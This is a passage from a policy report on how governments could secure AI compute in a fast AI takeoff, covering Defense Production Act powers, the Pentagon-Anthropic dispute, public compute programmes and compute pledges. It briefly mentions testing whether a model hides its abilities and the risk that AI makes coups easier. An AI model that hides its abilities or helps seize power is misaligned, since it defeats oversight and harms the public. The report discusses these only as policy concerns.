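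This exception could matter a lot in a takeoff. OpenAI's Jalapeño chips might qualify if OpenAI kept them all for itself, and so might a developer's best model if only its own staff had used it. A developer that kept its strongest AI-research model to itself would then have a better legal argument for refusing the government than one that had put the model on sale. Companies that rent out their chips could hardly use this argument, because they already sell computing time.

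### Compelled contracts and allocation

Title I, codified in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require "any person he finds to be capable" to accept and perform a priority contract. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence.

The president can use allocation to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. He must also find that the government could not otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

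A president can make these findings quickly. On March 18, 2020, five days after declaring a national emergency over COVID-19, President Trump made both for health and medical resources in one sentence of an executive order. The limit also mentions only materials. Chips are clearly materials, but rented computing time looks more like a service, so a court might have to decide whether the findings apply to cloud computing.

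A separate part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System* covers several types of allocation order, which companies must accept. A set-aside would require a cloud company to reserve capacity, perhaps a tenth of its chips, for future rated orders. A directive would require a company to do something or stop doing it, such as supplying a particular customer. An allotment would limit how much of a resource could go to a given use, such as how many chips a developer could use for training.

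In a takeoff, allotments might be the most powerful of these. A government worried about one developer pulling too far ahead could cap that developer's research compute without buying any chips. It could also move compute from advertising and entertainment to medical research or cyber-defence.

Nobody can be sure how far the courts would let a president go. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites research by James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who describes the language of the allocation provision as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Baker found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as aluminium and copper. The main exception was during COVID-19, when the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical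 supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic needs.

The government's rules are narrower than the statute. The Energy Department's policy, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.217.50 Policy*, is to spread allocation orders fairly among suppliers and not to make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. It also rules out rationing at the retail level. Commerce, which would normally handle chips and cloud services, has a very similar policy. An agency can rewrite its regulations, but that takes time, and an order that ignored the existing ones would be easier to challenge in court.

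The Act also lets the president take action against hoarding and price gouging. Cloud companies that withheld scarce GPUs from startups might be vulnerable to such action in an emergency, though they could reply that they were saving the chips for their own work.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon came close to using the Act against Anthropic, a frontier developer. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24, he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or face an order under the Act.

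Rozenshtein's analysis depends on whether the government would have been demanding a product that Anthropic already sold. If officials had only wanted priority access to Claude on Anthropic's usual terms, they would have had a strong legal case. But they wanted something else, and Rozenshtein considers two versions of what they might have demanded.

In the milder version, Anthropic would supply the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that only the terms of sale differed, since the weights and capabilities were unchanged. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold Claude to nobody without them. The rules on rated orders give Anthropic some support, because a company may refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms. The allocation power gives the government more support, because it lets the president set conditions.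 Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that power arguably tilts the case towards the government, but he quotes another specialist, Charlie Bullock, who thought that neither side had "a slam dunk".

The more extreme demand, that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, looks much more like ordering a new product. Agencies such as FEMA have claimed the power to force companies to accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make, but Baker argues that the Act would need to grant that power clearly. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of sweeping powers drawn from vague statutes, and used that reasoning to strike down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

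Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to grant the authority. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which does grant some power to compel production. But Anthropic could claim that the First Amendment protects its decisions about how to train a model, and courts have not settled whether it does.

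The Pentagon never issued the order, as far as is publicly known. After talks broke down, it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic's technology as dangerous to rely on and the other treated it as too important to do without. In September, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that President Trump thought existing laws, including the Act, could deal with threats from AI. It also reported that experts warned nobody had tested these laws against frontier models.

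Anthropic would probably have obeyed an order under protest while asking a court to suspend it, because wilfully breaking the Act is a crime. Courts can grant such requests within days, which would make a legal challenge useful even in a fast takeoff. But judges might hesitate to overrule the president on national security with so little time to consider the case.

The dispute concerned a model, but the Act seems better suited to obtaining compute than to obtaining a model that behaves as officials want. An hour on a chip is a standard product with a market price, and the chip doesn't need retraining to serve a new customer. The government would still need a model to run on the chips, either from a cooperating developer or one that is free to download.

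### Consolidation in AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario describes a much larger intervention. In one ending, the United States slows down to make its AI safer, and the president uses the Act to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to the leading developer, a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent.

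In the scenario's reasoning, consolidation would put the leader further ahead of foreign rivals, so it could spend time and compute on safety. It would also keep American companies that are behind from cutting corners to catch up. But consolidation would also concentrate power, which could make an AI-enabled coup easier.

The figures would be hard to reproduce with compute as it was at the end of 2025. The five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates together used about 38 percent of all operating compute, so the government would also have had to take chips from advertising systems, cloud customers and smaller developers to reach 50 percent.

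The legal basis would also be weak in places. An allocation order could perhaps stop companies from using their chips for frontier training and reserve the capacity for OpenBrain, but it is less clear that the president could force them to sell the chips. The original Act of 1950 let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had acted without authority from Congress. Shutting down five companies' projects would also be hard to reconcile with a policy against taking a disproportionate share from anyone.

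A president might get much the same result without transferring any property. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, so the government could give OpenBrain a priority rating for its orders with those same companies. They would then have to displace its rivals to fill the orders. Officials would need to show that OpenBrain's work was for national defence, and the rivals would surely sue, but this route relies mostly on the Act's best-established power.

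### Dodge's public cloud

Dodge proposed in 2024 that the federal government use the Act to spread access to compute. It would buy GPUs and build a public cloud, mainly for its own agencies at first and later also for researchers and others. He wants to reduce dependence on the few companies that dominate cloud computing. Congress could fund this, but Dodge argues that a president could start without new legislation.

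The purchases would come under Title III. The president would normally have to determine that GPUs were essential to national defence, that industry would not supply enough without help, and that buying them under the Act was the most practical and cost-effective solution. Congress would also have to approve any action above $50 million. The president can waive these requirements in a national emergency, or by finding a shortfall that would "severely impair national defense capability". Dodge notes that presidents often waive them, and the COVID-19 orders did so for the whole emergency.

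If Nvidia had a long waiting list, the government could add a priority rating to its own order under Title I of the Defense Production Act. Dodge cites the baby formula shortage of 2022 as a precedent, when the Biden administration used the Act to help manufacturers get ingredients. He accepts that a large government purchase could displace important private uses until chip production caught up.

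Money would limit the plan more than law. Congress appropriated $588 million for the Act's fund in fiscal year 2024. Dodge gives a price of up to $30,000 for an H100, so:

$588,000,000 ÷ $30,000 = 19,600 chips

19,600 ÷ 20,000,000 ≈ 0.1 percent

The whole appropriation would have bought about a thousandth of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, with nothing left for buildings, networking or electricity. A $50 million purchase, the largest that wouldn't need congressional approval or a waiver, would have bought fewer than 1,700 chips. On the full 19,600 H100s, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about two years and nine months. DeepSeek V3's final run would take six days, so the chips could still be valuable to researchers who had none.

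Funding for the Defense Production Act could grow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* reports that the Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, nearly 100 times what Congress appropriated for 2026. At $30,000 each, that would buy about a million chips, or 5 percent of the number sold by the end of 2025. But $30 billion of the request depended on a separate budget bill, and the administration has other plans for the Act, including weapons and energy.

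Dodge recommends that Congress raise the fund's $750 million cap and exempt GPUs from the $50 million limit, as it has done for certain other defence materials. That would make his plan more practical but remove much of its appeal as a way around Congress. A president could probably start a public cloud under the Act, but would need Congress to fund one large enough to matter to a frontier developer.

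Whether the Act covers a cloud also depends on whom the cloud is for. One for defence agencies fits easily, but one for startups and university biologists fits only if wider competition in AI counts as protecting infrastructure. The Mercatus Center has argued that President Biden overreached by using the Act to regulate AI, when earlier presidents had used it for tangible supply and production problems. Buying scarce chips is closer to those earlier uses than regulating models is, so the objection is weaker against Dodge's plan.

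### Finding out who has what

A government that wanted to allocate compute would first need to know where it was. Title VII allows the president to demand reports and records from companies, which could replace estimates like those Epoch AI makes from chipmakers' revenue.

President Biden used this power in his October 2023 executive order on AI. It required developers to report on the training of their most powerful models, their safety test results and how they protected model weights. Companies also had to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Reinstating something similar would be a modest step compared with allocating chips. If the government did it before an emergency, officials wouldn't have to spend the first weeks of a takeoff counting chips.

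Title VII also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies that might otherwise violate antitrust or contract law, according to The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*. Cloud companies could use such an agreement to pool spare capacity for an urgent public project, and competing developers could use one to jointly limit their training runs.

The president must first find that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes President Trump making this finding for munitions on June 11, 2026. He could make the same finding for AI just as quickly, but companies would still have to be willing to cooperate.

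### Who gets paid, and where the Act stops

A company that fills a rated order receives its normal price, so the main losers would be the customers it displaced. The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, but a contract to buy something doesn't always count as property for this purpose.

Two Supreme Court cases that arose from the First World War illustrate the difference. The government took a steelmaker's entire output, and a company named Omnia lost the steel it had a contract to buy cheaply. In 1923 the Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing. The government also took the output of a hydroelectric company at Niagara Falls, which cut off water that a paper mill had leased the right to use. In 1931 the Court held that the government had to pay the mill.

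By analogy, a developer that leases particular machines, as Anthropic does through Broadcom, might have a better claim than one that buys cloud services. In the earlier example, where rent jumps from $2.35 to $8, losing a million H100s for three months would cost the tenant about $12 billion. But payment might arrive years later, and it would not restore a lead in AI research.

Foreign factories are a harder limit because Commerce's rules have no authority outside the United States. Nvidia could not pass a priority rating on to TSMC in Taiwan or to the memory makers in South Korea. TSMC's Arizona factories would have to comply, but some of their wafers may still need packaging in Taiwan. A rated order could therefore change who received the chips that reached American companies, without increasing the number that Asian factories made for them.

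The United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute, so most of it is within the US government's reach. Officials could also press American companies to serve the government from their data centres abroad, if the host countries allowed it.

Britain has a broader power that lasts for less time. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. They can do this only if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing laws might not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. No government has used this power. British ministers could take over a data centre more directly than an American president could,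 but Britain has far fewer chips.

### Too broad, and about to expire

Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that a tool for mobilising industry in wartime has become a general means for presidents to intervene in the economy. He argues that administrations of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. The R Street Institute's *What's the Defense Production Act and why do we care* adds that the limits on Title III are weak because the president can waive them.

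Recent events lend this some support. In October 2026, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million from the Defense Production Act fund for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Later that month, Roll Call reported that the fund was being used for projects with Republican backing, including a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York (*Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026).

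The objection is even stronger for compute during a takeoff. A president who could direct chips to a favoured developer might decide which company led the world in AI, and that company would have a strong reason to be loyal in return. But Congress could not have written a precise law for an emergency that nobody has experienced, and a narrower Act might leave the government unable to respond to a company that was accumulating dangerous power. Short time limits and public reporting would address the risk of favouritism better than removing the power.

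The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which a U.S. House committee approved in April, would let the president control a civilian market only in a declared emergency or disaster, and for no more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. It would also raise the maximum fine for breaking Title I from $10,000, about a third of the price of an H100, to $100,000. Neither change would do much in a takeoff. The president declares national emergencies himself, and a fast takeoff might last less than a year.

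Congress has so far extended the existing Act instead. A temporary funding bill moved its expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and became law in early September.

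As of December 6, the Act is due to expire in five days. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported on November 25 that Congress still had to pass either full-year spending bills or another temporary one by the deadline. The large majorities for the last bill suggest that an extension isn't controversial in itself, but a dispute over spending could hold it up.

If the Act lapsed, one part of Title I would survive. A 1975 law preserves the president's power to prioritise and allocate equipment and services in order to increase domestic energy supplies. The government could still direct scarce turbines and transformers to power stations, but it would lose its main power to put its own orders for chips first.

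## What public compute exists, and would it matter in a takeoff?

The Defense Production Act lets American officials put their orders ahead of other customers', but only while Congress keeps renewing it, and someone else still owns the chips. Governments could instead secure their own compute before an emergency. Many already have some, mostly for scientists. These amounts are tiny compared with what a frontier developer has, but several tasks a government would want done in a takeoff need fairly few chips.

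### Ownership, leases and vouchers

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, defines public compute as any scheme that uses government funds to give particular groups access to compute. A government can build general-purpose supercomputers, which run AI alongside physics simulations and climate models, or machines specifically for AI, as Britain has done. It can support a network of smaller centres, like China's city-owned data centres. It can also lease cloud capacity and share out the hours, or give researchers and startups vouchers to spend with commercial cloud companies, as India does.

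These schemes would fare very differently in a takeoff. At $2.35 an hour, a $1 million voucher buys about 425,000 hours on an H100. If a shortage pushed the rent up to $8, the same voucher would buy only 125,000. A fixed-price lease would keep its value as long as the supplier honoured it. An agency that owned a machine could clear the queue and give all of it to an urgent job that day.

It takes a government longer to arrange to own compute than to buy access to it from private companies. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) finds that speed is the main attraction of buying. The main drawbacks are that the government comes to depend on a few suppliers and learns less about the technology.

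Public compute schemes also serve different users. EuroHPC, the European Union's shared supercomputing programme, is free for researchers, and companies can use it if they publish their results, according to the Lawfare article *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025). A government that had promised its chips to thousands of researchers and small firms would need rules for taking them back in an emergency.

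### How much there is

The best-known American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It combines time on government supercomputers with contributions from companies. The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some of them, including a model that identifies crop pests and research on planning radiation treatment for cervical cancer.

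Nagar and Eaves put NAIRR's computing power at 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10^18 operations a second), or roughly 5,000 H100s. That works out to 754 trillion operations a second per chip, close to the 16-bit speed of a slower version of the H100. At the standard version's 16-bit speed, NAIRR's computing power would equal about 3,800 H100s.

NSF is now making NAIRR permanent. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the scheme, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will lead the centre. The money is for operations and coordination, not buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Even the full award would rent only about 340 H100s for the five years, at $2.35 an hour each.

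Other programmes will add some hardware. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, reports that NSF will initially support ten regional hubs. At $30,000 per H100, the full $100 million would buy about 3,300 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. NSF also expects its new Leadership-Class Computing Facility to become a key part of NAIRR. Its main machine, Horizon, is due to have about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or roughly 10,000 H100e, enough to at least triple NAIRR's compute.

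The Department of Energy has much larger machines. Its supercomputers Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan add up to roughly 105,000 H100e, based on their makers' stated speeds. They spend much of their time on scientific simulations, and El Capitan mainly does nuclear weapons work. In October 2025, the department announced two AI machines for Argonne National Laboratory: Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. Private partners will help pay for these machines and share in their use.

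The Department of Energy also leads the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments and a first round of 278 projects. Much of that money will presumably pay for research rather than chips.

California's CalCompute has no chips yet. The law behind it, signed in September 2025, requires a panel to design a public cluster by January 2027, and the state would still have to fund it.

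Britain's AI Research Resource had about 6,300 H100e in 2025, nearly all of it in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. That year the government promised another £1 billion and set a target of expanding the resource twentyfold by 2030.

EuroHPC has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 chips comparable to H100s. The EU is also setting up "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with support for researchers and startups. Nagar and Eaves report that the EU planned 15 of these by 2026, with nine new supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. In April 2025, the European Commission proposed up to five much larger "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, backed by a €20 billion fund.

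The table compares these machines with the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

| Public compute | H100e | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, 2025 | 3,800–5,000 | 0.2–0.3% |
| Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan | 105,000 | 6% |
| Solstice and Equinox, as announced | 278,000 | 16% |
| CalCompute | None yet | 0% |
| UK AI Research Resource, 2025 | 6,300 | 0.4% |
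| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| One EU gigafactory, as proposed | 100,000–253,000 | 6–15% |

The machines running in 2025 add up to about 140,000 H100e, or 8 percent of OpenAI's total. The gap is probably growing. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to have about four times as much compute by the end of 2026, and the two Argonne machines would be 4 percent of that.

China's government plays a larger part in organising compute. Nagar and Eaves describe a national network linking AI data centres and supercomputers, intended to make compute a utility like water or electricity. Chinese cities have opened more than 30 AI computing centres. But these programmes serve companies as well as researchers, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

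### What a government would need chips for

In a takeoff, a government would probably want compute to test private models before it or the public relied on them, do its own safety research, run advanced models for defence and public services, and keep essential services going if a supplier withdrew. Some people would also like it to train its own frontier model.

Testing is the easiest to estimate. Suppose a model uses a trillion weights for each token, which takes about two trillion operations, and the chips reach 6 percent of their peak 8-bit speed:

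1,979 trillion × 0.06 ÷ 2 trillion ≈ 59 tokens a second per H100

A thousand H100s would produce about 5 billion tokens a day. If testers gave the model 10,000 tasks, with five attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt, they would need 50 billion tokens, or about ten days. More thorough testing, such as retraining the model to see whether it was hiding abilities, would take more compute. But even ten times as much would be less than 1 percent of OpenAI's compute.

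Safety research varies much more in how much compute it needs. With 5,000 H100s, researchers could repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in 23 days, so they could train and study fairly capable models themselves. A run the size of Grok 4's would take almost 11 years on the same chips.

The compute needed for public services depends on how much work AI does in them. Epoch AI's estimates, used earlier, imply between 0.07 and 5 H100e for each AI worker. A team of 10,000 AI workers defending hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks would therefore need between 700 and 50,000 H100e.

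| Need | Compute | With 5,000 H100e | With 278,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test one frontier model | 1,000 H100e for ten days | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model like DeepSeek V3 for safety research | 2.8 million chip-hours | 23 days | 10 hours |
| Run 10,000 AI workers | 700–50,000 H100e | Perhaps | Yes |
| Do the work of two million officials | 140,000–10 million H100e | No | Only if the lower estimates are right |
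| Train a model on the scale of Grok 4 | 470 million chip-hours | Almost 11 years | 70 days |

The last figure understates how hard it would be to build a public frontier model. The final run accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. If a public laboratory needed a similar amount of experimentation, the whole project would take the two Argonne machines nearly two years, and private laboratories would have more advanced models by then.

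A reserve of a few thousand H100e could therefore handle testing and much safety research. A reserve of 50,000 could probably also keep a limited set of essential services running. No plausible reserve could replace everything a government had come to buy from AI companies. The more staff a government replaced with AI, the larger the reserve it would need, so keeping enough people who could do the most important jobs without AI might be a cheaper safeguard.

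### A model, staff and security

A government with 50,000 chips would get little use from them without a good model. Developers might refuse to supply their weights, or might attach conditions the government disliked. The government could use a freely downloadable model instead, but these usually trail the best private ones by some months. That gap would matter far more in a takeoff. If progress ran at nine times today's pace, a model six months behind would lack four and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace. Such a model might be good enough to process benefit claims but not to defend a network against attackers with the latest model.

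The cheapest remedy is probably a contract, signed in advance, that requires a developer to deliver its weights to a government site and keep them up to date. Engineers would also have to practise running the model there. Software written for Nvidia chips may need weeks of work before it runs well on the AMD and Intel chips in the Department of Energy's older machines, and a three-month takeoff would leave little time for that.

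The site would need excellent security too. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model elsewhere, so a developer would have good reason not to put them on a machine that thousands of university researchers log into. The national laboratories have long experience of classified work, which makes them better hosts than most public bodies. But tighter access controls make a site less useful to outside scientists, so it would be hard for one machine to be both an open research resource and a safe place for the most dangerous models.

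### The case for a public option

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper, that the government should build and run its own AI infrastructure alongside the private sector's. They want public data centres, public models and many more technical staff in government. In their view, NAIRR is too small and not truly public, because it relies on AI companies to contribute resources.

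Their main argument is that when the government depends on a sole supplier, that supplier can overcharge, or withhold a service because its owner disagrees with the government. They cite Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine relied on in its war with Russia. If the government could do the work itself, it would have an alternative, and contractors would have to offer better terms. Its engineers would also be better at judging what contractors were selling.

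Sitaraman and Pascal also expect private companies to underinvest in safety research and other work that doesn't make money. Nagar and Eaves make a similar argument about science. Everyone can use a new scientific finding, so the university that produced it earns little from it to spend on chips. Governments already pay for much of this research, and Nagar and Eaves think governments should now treat compute as one of its basic inputs.

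The Vanderbilt paper's most relevant claim for a takeoff is that publicly accountable officials in a classified facility should be the first people to encounter any AI that turns out to be extremely dangerous. That would happen only if the government had trained the model or a company had handed it over before using it. Because private developers are so far ahead in compute, a handover is much more likely, and it would require a law or an agreement more than a large public cluster.

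Sitaraman and Pascal also propose rules for private companies, borrowed from the regulation of railways and utilities. Cloud companies would have to serve all customers on equal terms, and the government could bar them from owning companies that develop models. In a takeoff, such rules might do more than public ownership to stop a cloud company from cutting off a rival developer, since they would cover millions of chips the government didn't own. But regulators would have to spot and stop discrimination within weeks.

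### Lockwood's criticism

Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI industry, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the Vanderbilt paper's authors misunderstand both the technology and the people who build it. His critique is a furious line-by-line response to the paper.

Lockwood objects mainly to the hope, stated in the paper, of hiring "more affordable mission-driven staff". He calls this absurd, because the government would have to pay leading AI engineers more than the president earns to compete with industry. Slow organisations also put off ambitious people.

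Lockwood also thinks the authors misunderstand the supply chain. They compare cloud companies to railways that owned coal mines and could refuse to carry rivals' coal. Lockwood replies that coal and railways were each useful without the other, whereas a data centre is useless without GPUs and a GPU is useless without a model to run. He adds that a public cloud would still depend on private firms, because nearly every chip designer relies on TSMC. He says it is "not tractable, full stop" for the government to train models that compete with the leading developers'.

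Government machines may be less dependable as well. Lockwood doubted in 2024 that a leading public supercomputer could finish training a trillion-parameter model, and asked what would happen to a public cluster if Congress failed to pass a budget. The federal shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days, nearly half the length of a three-month takeoff. The contractors that run most of the national laboratories can sometimes keep working for a while on money they already have, but a public reserve would need funding that didn't lapse.

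Lockwood prefers the partnerships that the Department of Energy and NSF already use, in which the government pays for national machines while contractors and technology companies build and run them. The Atlantic Council (2026) has since called for a new model of public-private partnership, citing the release of Anthropic's Mythos.

### The best reply

The best reply is to defend a smaller public reserve instead of a complete public rival to the AI industry. Testing, some safety research and emergency services need thousands or tens of thousands of H100e, and none of them requires the government to train a frontier model. Lockwood's preferred partnerships could supply this compute. A machine that the government owns and a contractor runs would still count as public compute by Davies and Vipra's definition. A smaller reserve also wouldn't need hundreds of star researchers, but it would need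 a few dozen very good engineers, and Lockwood's warning about pay applies to them.

Lockwood's argument is weaker on whether suppliers would ever withhold a service. He asked when a major technology company had done so over a political difference, and couldn't imagine a successful one doing it. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, Musk said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but he backed down within hours. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was still willing to sell on its usual terms, but the government could not get the service it wanted. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the United States cannot outsource the foundations of its security, and suggests government-led or open-weight models designed for defence.

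The Anthropic case also counts against a public option. A supplier's refusal can restrain a government that wants to do something dangerous, though Sitaraman and Pascal treat independence from suppliers as a benefit. A president with publicly owned chips, a publicly owned model and loyal staff to run them would depend on fewer people who could refuse, and Davidson and colleagues think AI could make coups easier in this way. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the government has abused its surveillance powers, and they call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. For an emergency reserve, those rules would have to specify who could use it, for what, and who could stop them.

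### Special compute zones

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a different bargain in early 2025, in which the government would help companies build data centres faster and the companies would have to protect their models from theft. The government would set up "Special Compute Zones" on federal land, at old coal plants and in other places suited to rapid building, each with room for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, 5 gigawatts of computing equipment would supply about 6 million H100e, more than three times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

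The proposal treats weak security as a market failure. A developer that spends enough to keep out the best foreign hackers may fall behind rivals that don't, even though a stolen model could harm the whole country. Lockwood thinks facilities for training frontier models are already at least as secure as classified data centres, but the Institute for Progress cites a RAND study that found they would need far more investment in security than they were likely to get. The unauthorised access to Mythos in April 2026 supports RAND's finding, though access to a model doesn't necessarily mean its weights were stolen.

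Companies in the zones would have to meet demanding standards for staff, hardware, networks and suppliers. Government agencies would help by screening employees, tracking chip shipments and attacking the data centres to find weaknesses.

The government could offer companies faster approval in exchange, which would be worth a lot to them. Electricity makes up only about 5 percent of an AI data centre's cost, but new transmission lines take ten years on average. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt site $550 million. If that cost grew in proportion to size, a 5-gigawatt site would lose about $27 billion, so a company might accept expensive security rules to get approval sooner.

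Parts of this plan are politically difficult. The Institute for Progress suggests using the Defense Production Act to move turbines and transformers to the front of the queue, and perhaps to bypass some environmental reviews and local restrictions. It acknowledges that waiving those reviews would break with current practice, and opponents would probably sue. But the government has taken up the idea of offering federal land, and in July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres and new power plants.

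Special compute zones would improve security but wouldn't give the public any compute. The companies would own the chips and decide what to run on them, so a government wanting to use them in a takeoff would still need a contract or a rated order. It could ask for a share of the capacity as part of the deal. Two percent of a 5-gigawatt cluster would be about 120,000 H100e, more than Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan combined. But even a new gas plant takes about three years to build, and the largest turbine maker was reportedly sold out beyond 2030, so few zones could be running at full size before the end of the decade. In a takeoff in the next two years, a government would have to rely mainly on data centres that already exist or are under construction.

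## Could compute be turned to public use before governments act?

Public clusters would give a government enough compute for testing and some safety research in a takeoff, but little more. Large new ones take years to build. Some people therefore want the companies that sell, own or use AI chips to promise to release some for public purposes if AI starts to advance very quickly. The chips could then be released without waiting for a new law. Nobody has set up such a scheme for AI chips, though in 2020 the US government and IBM organised something similar with supercomputers.

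### Who has proposed it

The most explicit version is Julian Hazell's *Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration*, published on his blog, *Muddy Clothes*, in April 2024. By a developer's "cognitive assets" he means all the AI work it can produce in a given period, which depends on its compute and the quality of its models. He wants developers to pledge a "non-trivial fraction" of this work to defence against catastrophe, including research on keeping AI under control, designing better policies, and strengthening cybersecurity and biosecurity. A developer could write the pledge into its charter or hand part of its assets to a separate body concerned with safety. He wants developers to decide early because selling everything to the highest bidder will be more tempting once AI work earns enormous sums.

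Hazell acknowledges that a developer keeping such a pledge might fall behind one that made none. Once AI does nearly all the research, research effort is roughly proportional to compute, so a developer that gave up 5 percent of its chips would need about ten extra days to do six months' research. Giving up 20 percent would add more than six weeks, which could decide a race between close rivals. Hazell suggests that developers agree on shared principles through a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

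In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed a version with a trigger, in response to a letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI research. Under IFP's plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would work out in advance which levels of risk were unacceptable. If automated research crossed one of these thresholds, the government would consider ways to move staff and compute from the riskiest research to safety work, society's defences or wider use of existing AI. IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to the guidelines yet. It thinks most of their value would come from government and industry planning together for "the day after".

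IFP's list of acceptable uses is much broader than Hazell's. A developer could comply by moving chips from research to paying customers. This makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it might produce no compute for the public.

Other proposals would need governments to act first, so they are an alternative to advance promises by companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests both an international agency to monitor national rules on frontier AI and a partnership between companies and a US-led group of allies.

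No organisation currently has the job of collecting the AI chips pledged under these plans and deciding who may use them in a takeoff.

### The COVID-19 consortium

The nearest precedent, the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, took less than two weeks to set up. On March 11 and 12, 2020, IBM and other supercomputing specialists began discussing how their machines could help against COVID-19. IBM's research director, Dario Gil, called the White House science office, according to the data centre publication DCD. The office began backing the plan on March 17, and President Trump announced the consortium on March 22. The first research proposal arrived on March 24, and the first project started on March 26.

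*The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022), an account by the consortium's organisers, reports that the group grew within months to 43 members. Its founders included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, two universities, NASA, the National Science Foundation and five national laboratories. The members' combined capacity grew from 300 to 600 petaflops (one petaflop is 10^15 operations a second) and included over 50,000 GPUs. If those were all Nvidia V100s, a common research chip at the time, they would equal about 3,200 H100e, or 0.2 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

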